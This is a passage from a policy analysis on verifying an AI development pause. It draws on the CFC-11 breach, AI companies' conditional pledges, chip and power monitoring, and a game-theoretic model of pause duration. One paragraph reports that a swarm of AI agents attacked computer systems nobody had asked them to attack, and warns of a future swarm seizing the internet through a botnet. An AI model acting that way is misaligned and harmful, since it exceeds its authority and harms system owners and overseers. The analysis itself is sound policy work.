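Hawaii is too far from Asia for anyone to work out quantities that way. Rigby, Park and colleagues (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind often brings polluted air from the Chinese mainland. They used models of how the wind carries pollution to find the map of emissions that would best reproduce the peaks in these measurements.

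The map showed the increase mainly in Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. The researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than before. UNEP, the UN's environment program, says this was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. In a later review, Chipperfield and colleagues give 60%, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The rest could not be located because the stations covered too little of the world.

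Each kind of evidence answered a narrower question than the one before.

| Evidence | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Slower fall in the global average | Emissions had probably risen | Where, and how much was due to weather |
| Wider gap between hemispheres | The source was in the north | Which continent |
| Autumn air at Mauna Loa | Eastern Asia contributed | How much |
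| Peaks at Gosan and Hateruma | The amount from eastern China | Other regions, and who was responsible |
| Interviews with foam makers | Which firms used the gas, and why | The total amount |

*Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), came out less than two months after the *Nature* paper and before the map. It presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam, and executives told EIA that this was common practice. Like the defector from the Soviet germ program, the executives could explain what investigators could not learn from remote measurements. But they might not have talked to anyone if the air samples had not prompted investigators to ask.

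### China's crackdown and the fall in emissions

Chinese officials dealt with 14 cases involving illegal CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tons, according to China Daily. In July 2018 they demolished two hidden factories, one behind a seafood workshop, and in May 2019 they destroyed a third. The government described these raids to the other parties in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Inspectors found about 43 tons of CFC-11 at the three sites, less than 1% of one year's extra emissions from eastern China.

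Inspections of foam makers found little as well. Between August and October 2018, officials visited 1,172 companies, tested products from 394 and punished six. By contrast, more than 85% of the companies that EIA had surveyed admitted using the gas, according to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. EIA's sample may have been unrepresentative, and many firms may have stopped using the gas or hidden their supplies after two months of international publicity.

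Controlling the raw material looked more promising than policing the foam makers. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, and only 16 Chinese plants generated that chemical as a by-product. By contrast, PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use as blowing agent* reports about 3,500 small and medium-sized firms in the rigid foam industry. From June 2019 the government kept inspectors at all 16 plants and ordered the plants to install meters. Ten producers of another refrigerant also offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for reports of illegal activity.

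*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions then fell by 18,000 tons, give or take 6,000, in a single year. This brought the total to about 52,000 tons, close to the average for 2008–2012. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tons since 2014–2017, or roughly 60% of the global decline. Emissions had returned to their old level before the pandemic began, so it did not cause the drop.

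The crackdown probably caused much of the decline in CFC-11 emissions, but illegal production may have begun shrinking before it was publicly known. Factories often make CFC-12, a related gas, alongside CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues report that CFC-12 emissions from eastern China dropped suddenly in about 2016, and that carbon tetrachloride emissions there fell in about 2017. Global CFC-11 emissions remained high through 2018, so publicity and enforcement may have sped up a decline that had already started.

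### Why nobody copied the breach

A foam maker quoted in Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* said the legal alternative cost about $150 a ton more. Montzka's team estimated in 2021 that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tons a year. At $150 a ton, illegal users together saved between $4 million and $15 million a year. Some users also said CFC-11 made better foam, so the full benefit was somewhat larger. It was still tiny for a country of China's size.

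Other countries had lost nothing to the Chinese firms that they could win back by producing CFC-11 themselves. A government that resumed production would have had to revive an obsolete industry to give its foam makers a similar saving, and it would have further damaged the ozone layer that protects its own citizens.

The harm built up slowly, too. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that every million tons of extra CFC-11 delays the ozone layer's global recovery by about three years. Extra emissions in 2014–2018 were roughly 17,000 to 37,000 tons a year, so each year of the breach delayed recovery by three to six weeks. The total delay is five to sixteen months globally and up to three years over Antarctica. New foam will release more of the gas for decades. A response in 2019 still prevented most of the damage that continued production would have caused.

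These numbers show why the agreement could withstand a five-year detection lag. If mutual restraint yields 3, cutting the payoff of an unanswered breach from 5 to 3.1 in the lag condition raises the longest tolerable lag from about 7 years to 30.

In a race that one side could win permanently, a five-year detection lag could easily be longer than the breakout time. The CFC-11 case cannot show whether governments would keep their promises under that pressure, because none of them faced it. Other governments' restraint probably depended very little on China's, just as the American halt to germ weapons had not depended on Soviet compliance.

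### Cheating firms and cheating governments

An air sample cannot show whether a government ordered the production or failed to notice it. Other evidence suggested that firms were responsible. Producers worked in disused buildings and moved often to avoid inspectors, which they would not have needed to do if Beijing had been protecting them. However, one company representative told EIA that local officials telephoned before inspections so that the factory could shut down.

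The national government had also done too little to make cheating expensive. Fines ranged from about $750 to $150,000. A firm that used 100 tons of CFC-11 a year saved about $15,000, so the smallest fine would not have deterred it even if inspectors were certain to catch it. The largest fine would have deterred it if inspectors had more than a 10% chance of catching it each year. Inspectors could also confiscate goods, but neither penalty was much of a threat to a firm with a friend in the local environmental bureau.

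This distinction affects what the other parties should do. If a government is cheating, they have to persuade or threaten it. If its firms are cheating, the government can search buildings, cut off raw materials and arrest the owners, and retaliation would punish the one party able to end the breach. The members of the Montreal Protocol chose to cooperate, agreeing to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions" (IISD, 2018).

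A guilty government could exploit this leniency by blaming rogue firms and demolishing a few workshops. China's early response gave some grounds for suspicion. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that the country's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings. But the other parties did not have to rely on China's word, because the stations that had measured the rise in emissions could also measure the fall. By contrast, a government can destroy one hidden laboratory or missile in front of witnesses without revealing how many others exist.

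### Filling the gaps in the network

The source of part of the increase is still uncertain. UNEP describes a March 2022 NOAA study that compared 2009–2011 with 2016–2018 and attributed 86% of the global rise to Asia. Besides eastern China, western and tropical Asia probably contributed significantly. Few stations are downwind of those regions, so a new breach there might again take years to locate.

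The parties asked their scientific panels how to close such gaps, and work to extend the sampling networks is under way. China planned to start building its own monitoring stations in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022 and exploration of potential new sources* analyzes about 12,000 air samples from two sites in the region. It estimates that eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tons of carbon tetrachloride a year, roughly as much as before the CFC-11 breach began. The study identifies machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources, so the emissions do not mean that illegal production has resumed. To find out whether it has, monitors would need to track CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the same sites.

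## AI companies' conditional pledges and how soon a breach would show

Training an AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and staff who know what the chips are being used for. Most proposals for checking a pause rely on one of these, as training releases nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory could sample. For now, monitors would have little to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies that depend on what competitors do, but neither has pledged a conditional pause. The closest either has come is Anthropic's statement of what it expects it would do.

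### Policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original 2023 promise to pause, described in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, depended only on its own progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

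Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of them could lead to a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
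- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The commitment about being in the lead is almost the reverse of a conditional pause, since Anthropic would stop while its rivals were far behind and could continue once they caught up. Detection lag weakens it too. Suppose Anthropic can judge its rivals only by their released models, and the rivals test each new model privately for three months before release. An apparent three-month lead may then be no lead at all, so Anthropic would have to be much further ahead before it had clear evidence that nobody was close. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

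Anthropic can also change the policy at short notice. Its board must approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, and the company must publish the changes by the day they take effect. Competitors could therefore get less warning than the two days the Soviet Union gave before it resumed nuclear testing.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

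This works much like the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, which let members exceed a limit without ending the agreement. The high standard of proof guards against false alarms, but OpenAI would have to keep the stricter safeguards while it looked for proof. How long that took would depend on whether the rival had released its system. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only released systems, which anyone can test. The framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, and OpenAI might not learn of one for months.

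### From an expectation to a call for slower progress

Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a statement that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates the statement to June 4, 2026. The expectation applies only if someone first builds systems that can verify such a pause. Anthropic added that several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. It offered to help with the research. It cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, although a breach of that treaty took years to confirm. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*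 describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement that followed in July, asked the US government, not the signatories' employers, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included people who could influence company policy, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

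In September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), but their endorsements do not commit either company to a particular pace.

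Expecting a disaster within a year shortens the lag that a developer can tolerate, but it also makes racing alone less tempting.

### Amodei on pausing in November and December

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits were great, and developers could make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not make the technology safe.

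Anthropic announced two delays that do not depend on what competitors do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

On December 6 Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should pause as part of a global pause that included China, but not alone. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low" but thought the United States should try. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) adds that he considered a lasting pause even less likely.

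The two positions are closer than they look. A very low chance of agreement is close to "infeasible", and a verified freeze in China would remove the worry that an authoritarian state might get ahead. But a global pause would still delay the benefits of AI, and in November Amodei called a pause undesirable without making an exception for a global one. He now seems willing to accept that delay in return for what he estimates would be at least one or two extra years of safety research.

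He thought a general slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and restrict China's access to technology, while China would limit its AI development because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. If each government had its own reasons for restraint, as the United States did when it gave up germ weapons, the slowdown would depend much less on detecting breaches.

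The table separates what the companies and their leaders have bound themselves to do from what they have only predicted or recommended.

| Date | Statement | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause scaling or delay release | Its safety measures fall behind its models | Commitment, dropped in February 2026 |
| 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | It confirms that a rival lacks comparable ones | Permission it gives itself |
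| February 2026 | Anthropic will delay highly capable models | Evidence about its lead or its competitors' safety | Commitment, which it can revise |
| June 2026 | Anthropic would slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do so | Expectation |
| July 2026 | Governments should develop tools for pacing AI | None | Request by employees |
| September 2026 | Companies should slow down | Partly on government support and coordination | Call by Amodei, endorsed by Altman and Musk |
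| September 2026 | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | None | Commitment |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training and waits 14 days | None | Voluntary measures |
| December 2026 | The United States should join a global pause | It is verifiable and includes China | Amodei's stated position |

### Evaluators and a hotline

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei proposed that evaluators from organizations such as METR, which tests AI models, should report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and examine both how models are trained and the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

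Access to a company's daily work matters most for short promises. If Anthropic broke its 14-day rule, the violation would be over within two weeks, and only someone with that access would be likely to notice in time.

Anthropic's published reports would reveal a breach far more slowly. Its risk reports describe its models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If these reports came out every six months, work that began just after one report's cutoff could take about seven months to appear, assuming Anthropic disclosed it at all. The company also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but only about once a year.

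Other companies may also come to accept outside checks. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

Evaluators could eventually shorten the detection lag among American companies, but the companies would first have to make a promise that evaluators could check. A company can have excellent safety controls and still be training new models at full speed. Evaluators inside American companies also could not show the United States what developers in China are doing.

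The two governments now have a way to talk about AI accidents. Amodei's November essay welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline carries only what one government chooses to tell the other, so it is unlikely to reveal a secret program. It could still clear up a false alarm or let one side ask a direct question, as Britain, France and the United States did about Japan's battleships in 1938. A refusal to answer would be weak evidence, as Japan's was.

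杨 reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach an international agreement on AI safety, and that Amodei supports this.

### The antitrust objection

American companies that agreed to pause might be breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models could look very much like one of these.

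The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed safety test at one company leads others to pause similar work.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
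| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |

Written commitments, duties to notify competitors, verification and penalties for cheating would help a pause survive, but they would also make it easier to challenge in court because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The lysine cartel used output reports and forced purchases for similar verification and penalties.

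Companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but this defense might fail even if a court agreed to weigh harms and benefits. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was desirable. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a worldwide catastrophe, but a company might have to spend years in court and risk paying triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

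Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind the states. Congress could solve more of the problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

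Amodei also wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. This difficulty mainly affects promises between companies. If the United States and China agreed to a pause and each imposed it by law, American developers would be legally required to pause, as in Felstead's second remedy.

### Signs of a secret training run

Scientific American says that the most advanced AI systems' dependence on massive computing infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. That infrastructure also gives monitors something to look for, since a large data center takes months or years to build and is hard to miss. But its owners can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one for customers, so monitors would find it much easier to learn that a country has the means to break a pause than that it is breaking one.

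The table lists the main signs monitors could use to detect a breach. There appears to be no established estimate of how long detection would take with any of them, so the last column lists what the delay would depend on.

| Sign | What it reveals | What it leaves open | What the delay depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips an owner has, and where they should be | What the chips are doing | How often inspectors compare the records with the chips |
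| Data center inspection | Which chips are present and, with access to logs, what they have run | Activity at sites that inspectors don't know about | How often inspectors visit and how soon they get access |
| Power use | That a large facility is operating | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | How often monitors collect readings, and how long analysts take to explain them |
| On-chip reporting | A chip's location or workload | Activity on chips without this feature | How often chips report |
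| Whistleblowers | The purpose of the work and who ordered it | Whether the account is accurate | When someone decides to talk |
| New model releases | That a developer has made progress | Models that it keeps private | The time from training to release |

Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare it with the owner's records. If a country has a million registered chips and a forbidden run uses 10,000 of them, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of exposing the run, provided that the records on any chip involved would reveal it. For a run on 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Monthly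 samples could bring the detection lag down to a few weeks, but only for registered chips whose records inspectors can trust.

Monitoring power use would help detect a breach only up to a point. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a facility with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, about as much as a hundred thousand American homes, and would be hard to overlook. But if a pause let companies keep serving customers with existing models, their data centers would still use a lot of electricity, and a normal reading would not show whether training had stopped. A ban on all large-scale computing would be easier to monitor, but it would also end services that many people use.

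On-chip reporting could be the fastest of these methods, since a chip could in principle send a report every day. Countries would have to agree on what the chips report and trust that nobody was using the reports to steal secrets. Any pause that began soon would also have to cover the many chips developers already own, whether or not they can report this way.

Whistleblowers can explain the purpose of a project, which monitors might otherwise spend years trying to infer. How soon one comes forward would vary greatly between countries. Anthropic's policy requires the company to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. If 200 people at a company knew of a breach, and each had a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the average wait for the first disclosure would be about six months. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be five years.

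The Soviet germ program suggests how much lower the rate could be in a closed state. About 18 years passed between the edict of 1971 and Pasechnik's defection. If the program employed 3,000 people throughout, that was one senior defector in 54,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret laboratory with 200 staff would go an average of 270 years without a defection. The comparison is rough, since people can now leak documents without leaving the country, but it suggests that China would learn of an American breach from insiders much sooner than the United States would learn of a Chinese one.

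Companies can make it easier for insiders to report violations. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has violated its policy, promises to protect the people who make them, and does not let non-disparagement agreements prevent employees from raising safety concerns. It must promptly tell its board about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It does not have to tell the public, so competitors might not learn of the violation unless the person who reported it also went to a regulator or the press.

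Several slow detection methods can together reveal a breach fairly quickly. If five independent signs each take a year on average to appear, and each is equally likely to appear in any month, the average wait for the earliest is 2.4 months. The signs would not be fully independent, because a government that kept a data center off the chip register would probably also keep inspectors away from it. The earliest sign might also be too ambiguous to justify ending the pause, as Russia's missile tests were for about three years.

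### Leads measured in months

Whether a lag of several months is tolerable depends partly on how far apart the competitors are. The true gap is hard for outsiders to know because they can compare only released models, and a company may have a stronger unreleased one. Two hypothetical gaps, of three and seven months, show how much the size of the gap matters.

In the table's scenario, American developers pause while a Chinese developer secretly continues at the leaders' pre-pause pace. The table shows how far behind or ahead of the paused American models the Chinese developer would be when the American response took effect.

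| Chinese position when the pause begins | After a total lag of 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 7 months behind | 4 months behind | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead |

Nine months is a large lead at the current pace. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, so a model nine months ahead could handle tasks nearly five times as long. An American breach would widen the existing gap. If an American developer began three months ahead and secretly continued for a year while its Chinese rival paused, it would end up 15 months ahead, and its models could handle tasks more than 13 times as long.

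A secret project might well move more slowly than this. It would probably have fewer chips than an open one, and once its rivals had stopped producing new models, a developer that was catching up would have no new ones to learn from. But it could move faster if AI took over more of the research. At twice the previous pace, a three-month gap would close in six weeks.

The lag a pause can tolerate also depends on how long the pause is likely to last. Amodei hopes a global pause would gain at least one or two years. In the Santa Cruz experiments, Friedman and Oprea's formula predicted that cooperation would vanish once the lag reached between 8% and 30% of the length of the game, depending on the payoffs. That is roughly one to three and a half months for a one-year pause, or two to seven months for a two-year pause. Monthly chip samples might meet these limits if the response were also quick.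 Half-yearly reports would be too slow in most of these cases, and waiting several years for a whistleblower would be too slow in all of them.

A larger American lead, which the export controls that Amodei favors could produce, would give monitors more time to find a Chinese breach before it changed who was ahead. But a pause would then hold China further behind for as long as it lasted, which may make China less willing to join. Japan left the naval treaties after demanding the same upper limit as Britain and the United States.

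## A model of how long a two-country AI pause can last

A country that leads in AI has some time to discover a rival's secret project before the rival overtakes it. That time can become too short even if the lead never changes, because a pause in training still lets countries build data centers, so the longer the pause lasts, the more chips a cheating country can use. Gan models this for a leader and a follower, and in the main example the pause can hold for 18.9 months.

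### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do machine learning engineering by itself, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers the whole scale in 18 months. The pause begins when the leader reaches 0, with the follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on the output of its models. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

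Suppose that learning accounts for 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. At its starting speed, the follower would close the gap in six months. But halfway there, learning has slowed by half, and the follower moves at only 60% of its starting speed. Near the end it moves at about 20%, because it has almost nothing left to learn. If research speed stays constant, the time it takes to catch up is

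ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 13%, which gives twelve months.

Nobody has measured the 80%; Gan inferred it from estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The group estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If catching up takes a year, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from learning, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Gan's full model assumes a six-month lead and that research speeds up as AI improves, which gives 81%.

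The follower's own research also speeds up during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples, so research capacity doubles every year. After one year of pause, u has fallen from 4 to 2, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months. After two years, u is 1 and the catch-up time is 5.2 months. The full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months, respectively.

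### What deters a breach and what both sides will pay

In this model, the breakout time is the catch-up time, so the response window is the catch-up time minus the response delay. Whether monitors can protect the pause within that window depends on what each country stands to gain or lose. Gan assumes that a country values survival at 1 and full control over the technology at 4, and expects to get half of that control after either a pause or a race. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

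| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Its own breach succeeds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs set a lower and an upper limit on monitoring.

1. Monitors find an ongoing breach at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a response window of w months is e^(−mw).
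2. Deterring a breach with these payoffs takes at least a 32% chance of a timely finding, as calculated earlier. Monitors can therefore miss it at most 68% of the time, or 1.5/2.2.
3. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The least monitoring that deters is 0.383/w findings a month.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average.
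5. The two limits meet at a response window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, monitoring that deters a breach costs more than the pause is worth.

A window longer than 6.89 months makes a pause possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to race, both will still race.

### Why the time runs out

The table follows the main example, in which the injured country can respond immediately.

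| Months into the pause | Response window | Slowest average detection that still deters | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 | No |

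The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

An inspection deadline that works at the start of a pause can also become too long. If monitors take ten months to discover a breach that began on the first day, the leader still has two months to spare. If the breach began a year into the pause and took as long to discover, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

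Gan's pause is due to last 36 months. In this model, a breach that begins in month 31.8 or later is not a threat, because the leader will restart before the follower can catch up. The approaching expiry date therefore makes a new breach less of a threat, which is the reverse of its usual effect.

A shorter pause could therefore avoid the problem. If the countries agreed to restart after 25 months, only 6.1 months would remain at month 18.9, and a new breach would come too late. By these figures, they could afford enough monitoring for as long as they needed it. But a country that cheated late would still enter the new race closer to the leader, a gain Gan's payoffs do not count.

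### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A response takes one month | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when new breaches stop being a threat |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
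| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

Each extra month a country needs to respond shortens the pause by about four months, because the follower's catch-up time falls by roughly a quarter of a month for every month that passes. This gives a government a strong reason to stay ready to resume, as the United States did after the 1963 test ban.

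Safety research can make the pause last longer by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulations, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the pause would still last longer than in the main example unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

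Closely matched rivals have much less time. A follower six months behind that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. Its progress does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

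If the two countries are equally capable, even a day of secret work puts the cheat ahead. How long the pause can last then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, but it cannot start if six months' worth is enough.

The true gap between American and Chinese developers is hard to measure, so neither government could be sure which of these cases applied.

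### How far to trust the date

The 18.9-month figure depends on numbers Gan chose to illustrate the model. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Halving it lets the pause run nearly to its scheduled end, and doubling it prevents any pause.

Equipment may be a small part of that cost. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about an American–Chinese agreement, put the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data center. But inspections can also expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason that arms control is rare. Gan's game does not include this risk. If a government counted it as a cost, and the total rose from 27 to more than 47 per unit of monitoring, the pause could not start.

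Deterrence also offers little protection against a rival that cheats anyway. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from the pause on better monitoring, a breach on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time, down from 68%. Monitors would need 18 months on average to find the breach but would have only 12.

Gan's main example fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, so the follower always has a year to discover that the leader is cheating. But the leader's computing power grows too. If the leader could win by secretly making 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond would shrink faster than the leader's, and the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

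The definition of winning matters just as much. In the main example, the follower wins if it passes the leader's frozen position. Suppose instead that a country wins only by being first to reach the top of the scale. A follower that cheated from the first day and met no response for three years would still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and finish first in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The follower would then have little reason to cheat, and the length of the pause would depend on the leader's temptation. By Gan's formula, the pause would last until about month 22.8.

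The main example also uses lower risks than the scenario on which Gan based the model. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75% chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and in Gan's simulations a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader found a breach and restarted, it would recover a half share of control worth 2, but would have only a 20% chance of surviving to use it. The expected value of 0.4 is less than the extra 0.6 that development costs, so the leader would keep waiting, and the follower would know this.

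No amount of monitoring can deter a breach in those conditions. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring is then affordable until month 10.4, which means deterrence works for a little over four months. Before month 6.1, the countries would need some other reason to keep their promises.

A much lower risk causes the opposite problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they will pay for adequate monitoring for only about three days. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3. The long pause in the main example depends on a risk high enough to make pausing valuable but low enough to make the threat to restart credible.

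A pause reduces the risk much more if the first country to finish can make the other's project harmless. In that case, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe in the simulations from 80% to 7%. If the other project continues regardless, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%, because the follower still has to pass through the dangerous stages with less safety research behind it.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms, which started price wars among honest firms in the cartel models, would make the pause harder to keep.

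### Agreements that are easy to leave

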